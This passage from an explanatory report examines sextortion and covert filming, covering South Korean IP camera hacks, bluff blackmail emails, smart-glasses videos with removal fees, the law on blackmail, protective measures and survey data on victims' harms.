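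Collecting the money was also simpler than for Jordan DeMay's blackmailers, who relied on five Americans to pass it on. The researchers followed the payments through two further transfers and could link less than 4 of about 280 bitcoins to a known exchange. More may have gone to exchanges they couldn't identify.

Spam filters are the best defence. If a filter stops 99 of every 100 emails, the cost of reaching one person rises from a hundredth of a cent to one cent, and about 1 in 58,000 of the people reached must pay for the spammer to break even. A language model could help spammers evade filters by writing a different email for each recipient, but it could hardly make the emails cheaper.

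A real photo should frighten more people than a bluff, but it takes more work to get. Suppose, using invented figures, that a criminal sends 10,000 emails carrying Stealerium, 20 people open the attachment, and the webcam takes compromising photos of 2 of them. If 1 in 10 such victims pays, he gets one payment per 50,000 emails. A bluffer might get only one per 480,000, but he can send 100 million emails a month and collect about 200 payments without infecting anyone's computer.

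A blackmailer who had a real photo would probably attach it, so an email that only describes a video is very likely a bluff, even if it quotes a real password. The recipient should still change that password everywhere they use it.

### 120,000 cameras and 1,193 videos

On 30 November 2025, South Korean police announced the arrest of four people accused of hacking about 120,000 cameras in homes and businesses. According to Financial News' *120,000 Home and Business IP Cameras Hacked* (2025), the four were not believed to have worked together. Police said two of them edited the footage into sexual videos and sold these through a foreign website for cryptocurrency. The other two hacked 15,000 and 136 cameras respectively and kept the footage, but police found no evidence that they had shared it.

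The police figures for the two sellers give a rough idea of what each camera was worth.

| | Suspect A | Suspect B |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras hacked | 63,000 | 70,000 |
| Videos made | 545 | 648 |
| Income | 35 million won | 18 million won |
| Income per camera | about 560 won | about 260 won |
| Income per video | about 64,000 won | about 28,000 won |
| Cameras hacked for each video | 116 | 108 |

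The first suspect made about US$24,000 and the second about half that, according to The Star's *120,000 home cameras were hacked for sexual videos, South Korean police say* (2025), a New York Times report. That comes to 38 cents per camera for the first suspect and 17 cents for the second. Hacking a camera at those prices would be worthwhile only if it took almost no time.

Breaking into a camera probably took almost no time. Police said the hacked cameras had simple passwords made of repeated characters or sequences. Jo (2025) reports in *How IP cameras become South Korea's quiet privacy risk* that many models accept "1234" or "admin", and some cheap ones need no password at all. Only one of the four suspects had a background in information technology. The others were unemployed, self-employed or ordinary office workers.

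The police accounts don't describe the tools, but the first suspect is unlikely to have typed his guesses by hand. At one minute per camera, 63,000 cameras would take 131 eight-hour days. It is much more likely that he used a program that tries common passwords on one camera after another, which doesn't require AI. The four totals add up to about 148,000 cameras, well over the 120,000 that police counted, so some cameras probably had more than one intruder. A police official told Jo that hackers often return to a camera once someone has broken into it.

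Finding footage to sell was probably more work than breaking into the cameras. Each seller got only about one video from every 110 cameras, and had to search through hours of recordings of empty rooms and then edit what they found. Software that recognises people in images could shorten the search, but nothing in the reports suggests that either seller used any.

### Selling instead of blackmailing

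The reports mention no blackmail by any of the four, though it might have paid better. FinCEN's typical range for an adult victim starts at $500. At that amount, the first suspect would have needed 48 payments to match everything he earned, or about one for every 11 of his 545 videos.

But a hacker watching a stranger in their living room may not know the person's name or how to reach their family, and would have to research each victim separately. *Real-Time Network Attack Detection and APP Implementation for Wi-Fi Based IP Cameras* (2025), a Korean engineering paper, notes that investigators have often been unable to trace leaked footage back to a camera's internet address. Even the police had contacted only 58 of the affected locations when they announced the arrests. A demand for money would also reveal the hack to the victim, who could unplug the camera and call the police.

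Someone who sells footage of strangers to a website doesn't need to identify the victims, frighten them or haggle, and can go on recording. Unlike a hacked camera, Stealerium gives a blackmailer the victim's contacts and messages, but it may take only one photo, with nothing compromising in it.

People may never find out that a hacker has sold footage of them. Three of the suspects faced charges of making or selling sexually exploitative material, some of it involving children. The head of the police unit told reporters that no one knew how many victims there were.

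The arrests may have hurt the website more than one would expect from the number of suspects, because the two sellers had supplied about 62% of the videos uploaded there in the previous year. If that share includes all 1,193 of their videos, the site received only about 1,900 videos that year. Police also arrested three people for buying or watching such material and asked the country's communications regulator to block the site. They recovered none of the sellers' income, which was gone by the time of the arrests, and referred the two to the tax authorities.

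The allegations against the four remain unproven, but a Korean court has convicted a man for an even larger break-in. In 2021 he hacked "wallpads", the control panels on apartment walls that often include a camera, in 400,000 households across 638 apartment complexes. The court sentenced him to four years in prison in May 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Security Expert Who Invaded Privacy of 400,000 Households Sentenced to 4 Years*. He was an information-security expert who had appeared on television, and he too had tried to sell his videos. The two sellers were still supplying the website the following year, so his sentence evidently didn't deter them.

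### Better passwords and safer cameras

A strong password takes far longer to guess. A four-digit code has 10,000 possibilities, and a program making one guess a second can try them all in under three hours. Eight letters and digits chosen at random have about 218 trillion possibilities, which would take nearly 7,000 years to try even at a thousand guesses a second. People seldom choose at random, so their passwords are usually easier to guess than this. The password also needs to be unique, because a hacker can try passwords from old data leaks, like the ones the bluff emailers quoted.

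The Korean case is consistent with this arithmetic but doesn't measure the benefit, because police described the passwords on the hacked cameras without comparing them with those on cameras that weren't hacked.

Many owners never change the password that came with the camera, so governments have begun to make manufacturers responsible for password security. Britain bans default passwords such as "0000". South Korea had no equivalent rule at the time of the arrests, but its radio regulator issued one about three weeks later. GCA Global's *Korea RRA Introduces New Password Security Requirements for IP Cameras* (2025) explains that, from 21 June 2026, passwords must have at least eight characters of three types, or ten characters of two types. To pass the official test, new cameras must also make users change the factory password, according to GCA Global's *Direct vs Cloud* (2026).

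Even a perfect password is useless if the camera doesn't check it properly. In November 2026 South Korea's consumer agency and its internet security agency published tests of ten home cameras, which 홍 (2026), in *가정용 홈캠, 사생활 유출 취약점 확인*, summarises. All ten needed security improvements:

| Problem | Cameras out of 10 |
|---|---|
| An outsider could download footage or operate the camera | 3 |
| Insecure connections that could expose user data | 8 |
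| Weak password rules | 5 |
| No stated end date for security updates | 6 |

Five cameras still had weak password rules almost five months after the new requirements took effect, though some may have been made before the change. The agencies told the manufacturers how to fix the faults. When the results came out, two of the three makers whose cameras exposed footage had done so, and the third was still working on it. Testing therefore led to quick fixes, at least for the worst faults, and each fix protects every owner who installs it.

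South Korea had offered manufacturers a voluntary security certificate since 2018. It cost between 60 million and 200 million won, more than the first suspect earned from the 63,000 cameras he broke into. In the first half of 2025, only 13 of about 3,000 domestic makers of connected devices applied. Chinese companies made nearly 80% of the cameras sold in the country, and none of them had the certificate. In December 2025 the government was preparing a law to require certified cameras in places such as gyms, swimming pools and hospitals, but not in private homes.

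Compensation claims and fines could give manufacturers another reason to spend more on security. Verkada, a Californian camera company, agreed to pay nearly $3 million to settle a US government lawsuit over a 2021 break-in that affected about 150,000 cameras. That is just under $20 a camera, more than 50 times what the first Korean suspect earned from each camera he broke into.

Hackers can also break into cameras without guessing passwords. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Compromise More Than 14,500 Dahua Cameras in 35-Day CameraSwarm Campaign* (2026) describes hackers who guessed some passwords but also exploited software faults and generated recovery codes from cameras' serial numbers. Most of the cameras were in Ukraine and Russia, so the motive may have had more to do with the war than with pornography. A longer password doesn't stop these other methods; the manufacturer has to fix the fault, and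 the owner has to install the update. Kim Yong-dae, a security researcher at the Korean university KAIST, also warned Jo that breaking into a single cloud server that stores footage from many cameras could expose a huge amount at once.

The Korean engineers designed a defensive phone app that uses machine learning to recognise attacks in a home camera's network traffic and warn the owner. They developed the method with a public dataset of network traffic, which can't show how many false alarms a family would get in a year. The app would also have more trouble detecting an intruder who guessed the right password on the first try, because his activity could look much like the owner's.

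### Covers, detectors and deletion

Covering a laptop's webcam stops Stealerium from photographing the person in front of it, however the program got onto the computer. The program can still take a screenshot and steal passwords. A cover also helps against the bluff emails, because someone who always keeps it closed knows the video they describe can't exist. Home cameras are harder to cover, since people buy them to watch a room while they are out. But an owner can unplug the camera when everyone is home, or point it at the front door instead of the bed.

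Hidden-camera detectors solve a different problem, since the owners of hacked home cameras already know where the cameras are. South Koreans have worried for years about cameras that voyeurs hide in public toilets and motel rooms, and police made nearly 50,000 arrests for sexual filming between 2011 and 2022. Some detectors shine a light around the room and look for the bright reflection from a lens. Others look for a device sending video over Wi-Fi. One way to recognise such a device is to walk around and see whether its traffic increases, because a moving scene usually takes more data to transmit than a still one. Wi-Fi detectors can't find a camera that saves its footage to a memory card instead of transmitting it, and a motel guest may not be able to see what is on the local network.

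None of these measures can bring back footage that someone has already sold. South Korean police assign officers to individual victims, offer counselling, and refer victims to the Digital Sex Crime Victim Support Center. They also help victims get illegal videos deleted or blocked, which can spare them from searching for copies of their own abuse and arguing with foreign websites.

But the help only reaches people whom the police have found, or who have found the footage themselves. This is a serious limitation with hacked cameras, because the people recorded had no contact with the offender and may not know that anyone was watching. Investigators could start with the seized videos, since they can look for copies of a video before they know who is in it. They still have to identify the people in it before they can warn them.

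## A woman filmed with smart glasses in London: payment asked for removal

In May 2026 the BBC reported that a stranger had filmed a woman called Alice in a London shopping centre. He was wearing smart glasses, which look like ordinary glasses but have a camera in the frame. He put the video online, where it got about 40,000 views.

Alice wrote to the man's account and asked him to take the video down. According to Futurism's *Pervert's Dream*, he replied that it "fully complies with the law" and that he didn't have to remove it. He said he understood that some people wanted content removed, and that in such cases he usually offered "the option of removal as a paid service". The man denies requiring payment. Platforms took the video down, and the police investigation stalled.

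The man asked a stranger to pay for the removal of a video that embarrassed her. This resembles sextortion, but it was not sextortion because the video wasn't sexual.

A sextortionist normally threatens to publish an image, but this man published the video first. His leverage was that it would stay up and more people would see it. He also didn't have to find out who Alice was or frighten her into answering, because she wrote to him. Publishing first also helps him find people who might pay, since only someone who minds being in the video will ask for its removal.

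Charging for removal can also be profitable even if few women pay. Suppose a man posts 200 videos, ten women ask him to remove theirs, and one pays £100 (all invented figures). Answering the ten emails might take him an hour. He may already have earned money from the views, so he loses little if nobody pays. The word "usually" in the email Alice received suggests that she wasn't the first person to ask.

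### Is a removal fee blackmail?

In England and Wales, section 21 of the Theft Act 1968 defines blackmail as an unwarranted demand with menaces, made for gain or to cause someone a loss. The maximum sentence is 14 years. Three parts of that definition are open to argument in a case like Alice's.

One question is whether the man made a demand. Alice brought up removal, and he described a service he offered. Courts can find a demand in polite words, so calling the money a fee doesn't settle the question. His denial could settle it if he would also have removed the video for free.

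Another question is whether he used menaces. Judges have long taken the word to cover threats of anything unpleasant, not only violence, and the threatened act can be legal. A man who demands money to keep quiet about a neighbour's affair is a blackmailer, even though he would be free to gossip about it. So the claim by the man in this case that his video was lawful is a weaker defence than it sounds. It is less clear whether leaving a video online counts as a threat when it was there before anyone mentioned money.

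A demand is not unwarranted if the person making it honestly believes that he has reasonable grounds for it and that the threat is a proper way to back it up. In his email, the man justified the fee by saying that removal meant taking down content. A jury might accept that he saw the fee as compensation for lost views, or it might think he knew the woman would be paying out of fear.

An American case shows that a prosecution over removal fees can succeed. In 2015 a California jury convicted Kevin Bollaert of extortion and identity theft. He ran a website where people posted nude pictures of others without their consent, and a second website that charged the victims up to $350 to remove them. His business model resembled the one in Alice's email, but a case involving nude pictures is much easier to prosecute than one involving a conversation in a shopping centre.

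Police tend to consider only whether the filming was legal. Futurism describes another British woman who was filmed, in a video that had more than a million views. When she reported it, the police told her they could do nothing because filming people in public isn't illegal. A man filmed an events organiser named Anne-Marie on holiday in Malta, and police there and in the UK told her much the same, according to a CNN report carried by ABC 17 News. Neither woman's account mentions a fee for removing the video, and without a demand for payment there is no blackmail to investigate.

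Victims might do better in civil court. In *People are going to extreme lengths to stop themselves from being filmed* (Hong, 2026), the American lawyer Gene Kang says that someone who sees a raised phone and doesn't object has arguably consented to being filmed. That argument is much weaker if the person didn't know about the camera, so Kang thinks the woman in London could have a privacy claim. She would still have to find the man who filmed her and pay a lawyer, probably more than he asked for to remove the video.

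### The investigations in Paris

In France, by contrast, the Paris prosecutor's office had opened at least one criminal investigation by 18 September 2026, according to The News International's *France probes smart glasses in sexual harassment and privacy cases* (2026). Four days later, RTL's *Lunettes connectées* (2026) reported several investigations, all following complaints from women about men who had secretly filmed them with smart glasses.

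According to Yaktu's *À Paris, des enquêtes après des femmes filmées à leur insu* (2026), a digest of French press reports, the prosecutors are investigating invasions of privacy and, where a man also touched a woman without her consent, sexual assault. One offence they are considering is publishing a person's image or words online without consent, which carries up to two years in prison and a €45,000 fine. The prosecutors' cybercrime section also tested the glasses to see what other crimes they could be used for, such as filming the codes to someone's cryptocurrency wallet.

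If that offence applies, a French woman in Alice's position wouldn't have to prove a threat or a demand, because posting the video would be the crime. A man who asked her for money to remove it would also find it harder to argue that he was selling a legitimate service. But these are only investigations, and no French court has ruled on whether the offence covers an ordinary street conversation.

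The men in the Paris reports earn money by posting the videos, according to Tech Times UK's *'Like He Had Betrayed My Confidence'* (2026). The reports don't mention removal fees. One woman who went to the police said, "I don't want my family to find this video." Blackmailers rely on that fear, so a man already making money from views could easily start charging for removals too.

E-Enfance, a French child-protection association that runs a helpline, had received about 30 reports related to such videos. It got TikTok to remove several, but some reappeared. A video can also reappear after a woman pays for its removal, because the man can delete only his own copy.

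As in France, police or prosecutors in Spain, South Korea, Japan and the United States have opened cases against men accused of secretly filming with Meta's glasses, YAC News reports in *Meta glasses used to film women and girls without consent* (2026).

### What the glasses change

Spy shops have long sold glasses with hidden cameras. The new ones are fashionable and popular, so wearing them doesn't look odd. Meta had sold more than 2 million pairs of its Ray-Ban glasses by the time Wang, Peng and colleagues studied wearers' and bystanders' views on privacy in *Mind the Gap* (2026). Some smart glasses now cost less than 100 Australian dollars.

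Someone filming with a phone has to hold it up, which gives the other person a chance to object or walk away. Someone wearing smart glasses can start recording with a spoken command or a light touch on the frame. On Meta's glasses, a small white light on the front blinks during recording, but Wang and colleagues point out that it is hard to see in bright surroundings and that people who don't know its purpose won't recognize it as a sign of recording. None of the women CNN interviewed had noticed a flashing light.

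Many victims therefore learn about the filming from someone else. The Independent describes how Zanjani, a 25-year-old social worker, politely turned down a man in sunglasses at a fast-food restaurant in Vancouver. A week later, a friend sent her an Instagram video of the whole conversation.

Publishing takes less work too. Wearers can stream live from Meta's glasses to Facebook and Instagram. Even if they don't, the pictures usually pass through online storage, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group.

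None of this depends on AI. Cheap, inconspicuous hardware made recording easier, and social media had already made it easier to find an audience. Someone wearing smart glasses has to spend more time on each victim than someone who hacks a home camera, and he must stand in front of her. But he gets a clear view of her face and can stage the scene himself.

### What the Sydney researchers found

Joanne Gray, Milica Stilinovic, Marcus Carter and Ben Egliston of the University of Sydney conducted the main study of these videos. They collected 350 Instagram videos that men had posted between September 2023 and March 2026, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Show How Meta's 'Pervert Glasses' Are Used to Harass Women* (2026). They searched for hashtags and keywords popular with pick-up artists, men who make a performance of approaching women and teach others to do it. Each video had to show a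 man approaching a woman in a public or semi-public place without any sign that she had invited it.

The researchers then classified how openly each man seemed to be filming and how he behaved. They classed about 60% of the interactions in covert videos shot from the man's point of view as potential harassment, according to the University of Sydney's *Smart glasses pose new harassment risks, new research suggests* (2026). Many of the women looked uneasy or tried to get away. Hong applies the 60% to all 350 videos, but the university gives it only for these covert videos.

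The harassment continued online. Comments were open on 93.3% of the posts, and the women faced abusive comments on around 43% of the videos (about 150). Some commenters revealed personal details. In a separate case that the BBC reported and 404 Media recounts, someone posted a woman's phone number with the video. Callers bombarded her for weeks, and men came to her workplace and repeated lines from the clip.

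The researchers also found that harassment tended to be more severe when the filming was more covert, but this doesn't prove that hiding the camera makes men behave worse. A man who plans to ignore a refusal has more reason to hide his camera. Women also react differently when they can see a camera, so a man who films openly may get a quick "no" and never post the footage.

The sample has other limits. The researchers looked for pick-up content, so their figures don't measure how often owners of smart glasses harass people. The men chose which encounters to post, presumably those most likely to attract viewers. The researchers also kept videos that looked staged, because it is often impossible to tell whether a video is staged, and staged clips can still make the behaviour seem normal. That is reasonable for a study of what viewers see, but some of the women may have been acting.

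The study is about harassment rather than extortion, and it does not estimate how many men charge for removal. But it does show that there is plenty of material that could be used for extortion.

### What AI could add

Alice gave the man her identity, or at least an email address, when she asked him to remove the video. Face recognition could let an offender contact women who have never seen the video. The software converts a face into a list of numbers and compares it with lists made from other photos. If the closest match comes from a company's staff page or a social media profile, that page may name the person. In 2024, two Harvard students demonstrated this with Meta's glasses and an existing face-search website. Their system could also look up some strangers' home addresses.

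At least one content creator has since paired face-recognition software with Meta's glasses in public. *Influencers Are Using Meta's AI-Glasses to Film Manipulative Feel-Good Slop of People* (Wilkins, 2026) describes how he uses them to film heart-warming scenes with people who don't know he is recording. His purpose is entertainment, but a blackmailer could identify a stranger in the same way.

A blackmailer often still needs the victim's name, and the South Korean camera hackers may have lacked it too. With a name, he can look for the victim's relatives and employer. Sometimes he can get it without the software. Many pick-up artists ask for an Instagram handle, and Stilinovic warns that a woman who gives hers may be giving strangers a way to work out her name and location.

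An offender could also turn a frame of the video into a synthetic nude. Clare McGlynn, a law professor who works on image-based sexual abuse, has warned that people could alter the AI in smart glasses to include nudifying software as well as face recognition. The glasses don't need that software, since an offender can put any frame through a nudifying tool later. For most victims the glasses would add little risk, because blackmailers already make such fakes from profile pictures. The added risk would be greatest for a woman who has kept her photos private, since a stranger could still get a clear picture of her on the street.

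| What the offender does | Known cases without coercion | Known cases of coercion |
|---|---|---|
| Films a stranger with smart glasses and posts the video | Many, in several countries | Alice's, though the man denies requiring payment |
| Uses face recognition to name someone he films with the glasses | Yes, for entertainment | None reported |
| Makes a synthetic nude | Very many | Yes, from online photos, but none reported from glasses footage |

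### Lights, shut-offs and warnings

Meta's terms of service forbid using the glasses for harassment or to infringe people's privacy. The company told Hong that it would keep strengthening its protections. It also says that wearers can't switch the recording light off, and that the camera stops working if something covers the light. Jim Waldo, a Harvard computer scientist, said, "They're not making it safe for the people around the consumer."

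People had started selling services to disable the privacy light on Meta's glasses. In July 2026 Meta announced that the glasses would shut off the camera if anyone tampered with the light (Moon, 2026, *Meta says it will disable the camera on its glasses*). *Meta Smart Glasses Update Targets Privacy LED Tampering To Thwart Secret Recordings* (Sweezy, 2026) presents the change as a response to these services. By early September Meta had disabled the cameras of thousands of users, according to *Meta Glasses Users Are Getting Their Cameras Bricked After Tampering With LED* (Maxwell, 2026).

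The shut-off makes secret filming riskier, because a man who tampers with the light may lose the use of his camera. But it protects only people who would notice the light and know what it means, and it doesn't apply to glasses from other makers.

A brighter recording light would be easier to notice, and French rights groups have asked for one. A sound would also alert people looking the other way. Phones sold in Japan and South Korea have long made a shutter noise for this reason. South Korean police still made tens of thousands of arrests for sexual filming, though the noise may have prevented many more offences.

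Wang and colleagues surveyed 232 current or potential wearers of smart glasses and 293 bystanders who might be filmed, all in China. The bystanders wanted much more say than the wearers were willing to give them, especially over prior consent and the sharing of recordings. Between 65% and 90% of the bystanders said they would take some defensive action in sensitive settings.

The researchers then had 20 people, a mix of specialists in human-computer interaction and experienced users, assess twelve protective technologies. Every approach had a drawback. A warning that everyone notices also interrupts the conversation. Systems that let people refuse to be filmed with a gesture or a marker on their clothes leave potential victims to protect themselves, and a manufacturer can ignore the signal. Automatic blurring of faces takes control away from the wearer, and strangers can't tell whether it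 is on.

Wang and colleagues suggest matching the protection to the place, with visible signals on the street, some form of negotiation in places such as offices, and automatic protection where people are most vulnerable. This would help people a lot in changing rooms and clinics, but it would have helped Alice less, because a shopping centre would probably get one of the lighter protections.

Some people have turned to phone apps that detect nearby smart glasses. Nearby Glasses, a free app by Yves Jeanrenaud, has had more than 100,000 downloads, although he calls it "an imperfect approach". A $3 rival called Antizuck reached third place among paid iPhone apps. It detected Pero's Ray-Ban Metas but worked only some of the time (*The Viral Smart Glasses-Sniffing App Is Informative, but Anticlimactic*, Pero, 2026). Both apps detect the glasses but not whether they are filming, so as more people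 buy them, most warnings in a busy shopping centre will be triggered by people using them for music or directions.

### Bans, and what blind wearers would lose

A gym, club or shopping centre can forbid filming on its premises even where the law allows it. More music venues are adopting no-photo policies, but Protein's *Surveillance chic* predicts that smart glasses will make these policies harder to enforce. Staff can spot a raised phone across a room, but they would have to look closely at every pair of glasses. Some guests will also have prescription lenses in their smart glasses, so they can't leave them at the door.

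Tech Times UK's *'Ban Convicted Sex Offenders From Buying Smart Glasses'* (2026) reports a narrower proposal that would not affect most buyers. However, many of the men who film women in the street have no conviction for a sex offence, and a man who has one could ask a friend to buy a pair.

A general ban would hurt people who rely on the glasses. A blind person can have them read a menu aloud or describe what is across the street, while keeping both hands free for a cane and a guide dog. Other wearers use them for translation or navigation. A loud recording signal would also cause problems, because a blind person who uses the camera all day would set it off constantly, and strangers might treat him as a voyeur.

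Face recognition raises the sharpest conflict, because blind people could benefit from it more than most. Civil liberties groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, want to keep it out of smart glasses altogether, and warn that stalkers and scammers could use it to learn where a stranger works or lives. A compromise would let the glasses recognise only people who have agreed to it, such as the wearer's friends and colleagues. That would help a blind man find his sister in a café without letting a blackmailer identify a woman he had just filmed.

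That limit would have to cover more than the glasses. Wilkins describes a creator who added separate software, and an offender could run a saved frame through a face-search website at home. Rules for the companies that collect and search photos of faces would therefore do more to prevent blackmail than rules for Meta alone.

None of these measures helps once a video is online. In July 2026 the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, promised to remove videos that harass people, including many of the pick-up clips. About a month later, 404 Media easily found pages of them. *Instagram Is Still Drowned in Creepy Smart Glasses Content* (Pero, 2026) reports that Business Insider also found dozens. These clips are hard to moderate because a video of a man chatting to a woman may contain no nudity, insult or threat, and moderators can't tell from the video whether she agreed to it.

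But the woman in such a video can complain to the platform. If it then took the video down within hours and blocked new copies, the man would have nothing left to charge for. Some people would misuse the system to hide footage of their own bad behaviour. It would therefore need an exception for journalism and evidence of wrongdoing, which would rarely cover a pick-up artist's video of a stranger in a shopping centre.

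## What victims report: how they were coerced and what it did to them

Police files and news reports mostly cover victims who came forward or died, but surveys can also reach people who told nobody. *Sexual Extortion & Young People* (2025), by the nonprofit Thorn, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 in autumn 2024. It asked respondents whether, before they turned 18, anyone had threatened to share a sexual image of them, real or fake, to make them do something, and 285 said yes.

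### Where the pictures came from

Thorn asked the 285 victims how the offender had got the picture. They could choose more than one answer.

| What the offender did | Share of victims |
|---|---|
| Took a screenshot of a disappearing message | 32% |
| Passed off a picture of someone else as the victim | 23% |
| Recorded the victim's webcam without consent | 20% |
| Got the picture from another person | 13% |
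| Made a synthetic nude with AI | 13% |
| Hacked a device or an account | 12% |

Of the victims, 44% said the offender had recorded them or taken a screenshot without consent, compared with 13% who reported a synthetic nude. Most of that 44% reported screenshots of disappearing messages they had sent. Secret webcam recording alone, at 20%, was only somewhat more common than synthetic nudes, and chance could explain part of that gap.

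The most common kind of fake needed no AI. Nearly a quarter of the victims said the offender had claimed that someone else's picture showed them. A 13-year-old girl wrote that a bully at school had done this to her. Thorn's *Trends in Financial Sextortion* (2024), the analysis of reports to NCMEC, also counted these false claims as fakes. It found fakes in 11% of the reports that included how the offender got the pictures, so the share involving AI must have been smaller.

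AI has probably become more common in sextortion since Thorn's survey. The older respondents were recalling threats from years earlier, when few offenders had nudifying tools, and the survey ended more than a year before people began using Grok to undress others in photos on X.

*Sexual extortion of Australian adolescents* (Wolbers, Cubitt and colleagues, 2025) found a much higher figure for altered pictures. In its mid-2024 survey of 1,953 people aged 16 to 18, 41% of the 220 victims said the offender had used digitally manipulated material, which could be a synthetic nude, a collage or an ordinary photo edit. The share was 47% among victims who had met the offender only online and 32% among those who had met the offender in person, which is consistent with strangers more often lacking a real picture.

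### How common the threats are

Two larger surveys asked about similar threats. The Cyberbullying Research Center's *Sextortion and Teen Suicide* covers American teenagers, and *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) covers adults in ten countries, including Mexico and South Korea.

| Survey | Who answered | When | Share threatened |
|---|---|---|---|
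| Thorn | 1,200 Americans aged 13–20, about their lives before 18 | Autumn 2024 | 24% |
| Cyberbullying Research Center | About 3,500 Americans aged 13–17 | May 2025 | 15.4% |
| Wolbers and colleagues | 1,953 Australians aged 16–18 | Mid-2024 | 11.3% |
| Umbach and colleagues | 16,693 adults, about their lives since 18 | Mid-2023 | 14.5% |

These rates are hard to compare because the surveys used different wording and covered different ages. Even Thorn's own results vary. In 2023 it found that only 6% of children aged 9 to 17 had received such a threat. Thorn thinks the crime has grown, but notes that the question came near the end of that survey, when people may have been paying less attention.

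The Cyberbullying Research Center gives a better idea of the trend because it has studied the same age groups repeatedly. It found sextortion rates of 5% in 2016, 5.3% in 2019 and 15.4% in 2025. AI image tools spread between 2019 and 2025, but so did financial sextortion carried out manually, and teenagers also sent more sexual pictures. Galoustian (2026), in *Study Finds Teen ‘Sexting’ Surge, Warns of Sextortion, Privacy Risks*, reports that 23.9% of teenagers in the 2025 survey had sent one, up from 14% in 2019.

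About half of the teenagers who had sent a sexual picture later became targets of sextortion. These victims make up about 12% of all the teenagers surveyed and roughly three quarters of all victims. If both figures come from the same question, the remaining quarter became victims without ever sending a picture, so the offender must have recorded, stolen or faked one, or bluffed.

Among the adults, 14.2% said someone had photographed or filmed them naked or in a sexual situation without permission, and 8% said someone had used digital alteration to make a sexual image of them. Secret recording was therefore more common than fakery here too, although these figures include people who were not blackmailed. Zheng reports in *One in seven adults have experienced someone threaten to share their intimate images* that Umbach works for Google, which also funded the research.

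The same survey asked adults whether they had made such threats themselves, and 4.8% admitted they had (Henry, 2024, *Sextortion*). Few of these people can belong to foreign gangs. Nearly half of the victims of image-based sexual abuse in the survey named a current or former partner as the offender.

### Who is asked for what

eSafety's *Sexual extortion* (2025), a guide for parents from Australia's online safety regulator, describes two broad patterns. Boys and young men more often face demands for money from strangers, many of them in overseas criminal groups. Girls and young women more often face demands for sexual pictures, sometimes from a classmate or a former partner. The surveys of young people mostly agree.

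| Demand | Boys and men | Girls and women |
|---|---|---|
| Money or something of value (Wolbers and colleagues) | 79% | 34% |
| Intimate material (Wolbers and colleagues) | 18% | 60% |
| Money (Thorn) | 36% | 13% |
| More sexual pictures (Thorn) | 29% | 43% |
| A meeting in person (Thorn) | 24% | 39% |
| Staying in or returning to a relationship (Thorn) | 23% | 21% |

Victims of both sexes were about equally likely to receive demands about relationships. These demands were more common among victims who knew the offender offline (36%) than among those who knew the offender only online (19%).

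Reports to helplines suggest that most victims are teenage boys, but surveys have found little difference between the sexes. Boys aged 14 to 17 made up 98% of the 394 under-18s who reported blackmail to Britain's Report Remove service in 2025, according to the Internet Watch Foundation, and 90% of the victims in Thorn and NCMEC's analysis. In the Australian survey, 12.1% of young women and 10.1% of young men had been victims, a difference that could be due to chance. Thorn also found similar rates among teenage girls and boys.

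Girls therefore seem to be victims more often than the reports show. A boy blackmailed for money by a stranger may recognise the scam from warnings at school, but a girl whose boyfriend threatens to share her pictures unless she stays with him may not think of it as sextortion, or may not want to report him.

AI and automation probably matter less to offenders who know their victims. A former boyfriend doesn't need to search for targets, and he may already have a picture. In Thorn's survey, 36% of victims knew the offender offline. A nudifying tool could still give a classmate new leverage. But AI and automation help most with threatening large numbers of strangers, so if attempts keep getting easier, the extra victims may be mainly boys.

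### Self-harm and suicide

In Thorn's survey, 15% of victims said they had physically hurt themselves in response to the threats. The share was 28% among LGBTQ+ victims and 10% among the others. Only 78 of the victims were LGBTQ+, so the 28% is about 22 people, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 38%.

Some of these young people may have hurt themselves because the offender ordered them to. Nine percent of all victims, and 18% of LGBTQ+ victims, said the offender had demanded it. The survey doesn't show how many obeyed, or how many others hurt themselves out of distress.

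The Cyberbullying Research Center found that victims were nine times as likely as other teenagers to have seriously considered suicide, nearly twelve times as likely to have made a plan, and more than nineteen times as likely to have attempted it. (FRONTLINE gives nine times as the figure for attempts, but the researchers' own account gives it for serious thoughts.)

These ratios don't prove that sextortion caused the suicide attempts. Lonely or depressed teenagers may be more likely to trust a stranger who seems kind, and some may have attempted suicide before anyone blackmailed them. Bullying, abuse at home or hostility towards gay teenagers could also increase the risk of both sextortion and suicide attempts. A one-time survey can't easily separate these explanations.

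Careless or joking answers can also inflate such ratios. Suppose 1% of the teenagers in a survey tick "yes" to everything. Among the rest, 15% are victims of sextortion, and 2% of victims and non-victims alike have attempted suicide. Teenagers who reported sextortion would then appear about four times as likely to have attempted suicide as those who didn't, even though sextortion had no effect on suicide attempts. Researchers try to remove such answers, but they can't recognise all of them.

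Individual cases give better evidence that sextortion can lead to suicide. Jordan DeMay died within six hours of first hearing from his blackmailers, and Elijah Heacock attempted suicide within an hour of the threats. Depression or loneliness may have made some victims more vulnerable, but the timing strongly suggests that the threats contributed.

More than 60 people under 18 worldwide have killed themselves after financial sextortion since the end of 2021, or about one a month. FRONTLINE attributes this count to Paul Raffile, one of the two researchers who tracked scammers to Lagos. NCJTC reports that 36 teenagers have died "as a direct result" of sextortion since 2021. This figure may be lower because NCJTC uses a stricter definition, covers fewer countries or stops counting at an earlier date.

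Any such count depends on someone connecting the death to the blackmail. If a boy deletes the messages and tells nobody, his family may never find out why he died. Raffile's figure also covers only financial sextortion, so it leaves out children whose blackmailers wanted pictures or obedience.

### Other harms, and whether a fake hurts less

Most victims suffer less visible harm. Wolbers and colleagues summarise a review of 12 studies in which children described anxiety, shame, lost friendships, isolation, and trouble at school and at home. In the survey of adults, 61% of victims of image-based sexual abuse reported at least one harm, and a third said the abuse had damaged their mental health. Women were about 1.7 times as likely as men to report this damage, and twice as likely to say the offender had abused them in other ways.

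Many of the adults wrote that they had lost trust in other people. One young American woman said she no longer knew how to tell whether a future partner was trustworthy. A Mexican man lost a relationship because someone implied that an old photo of him was recent. Others said the abuse hadn't affected them, often because nobody else had seen the pictures.

None of these surveys compares the harm done by real pictures with the harm done by fake ones. Umbach and colleagues break the harms down by gender and sexual orientation, but not by whether the picture was real. Wolbers and colleagues surveyed many victims of each kind, but asked them about threats and demands rather than effects.

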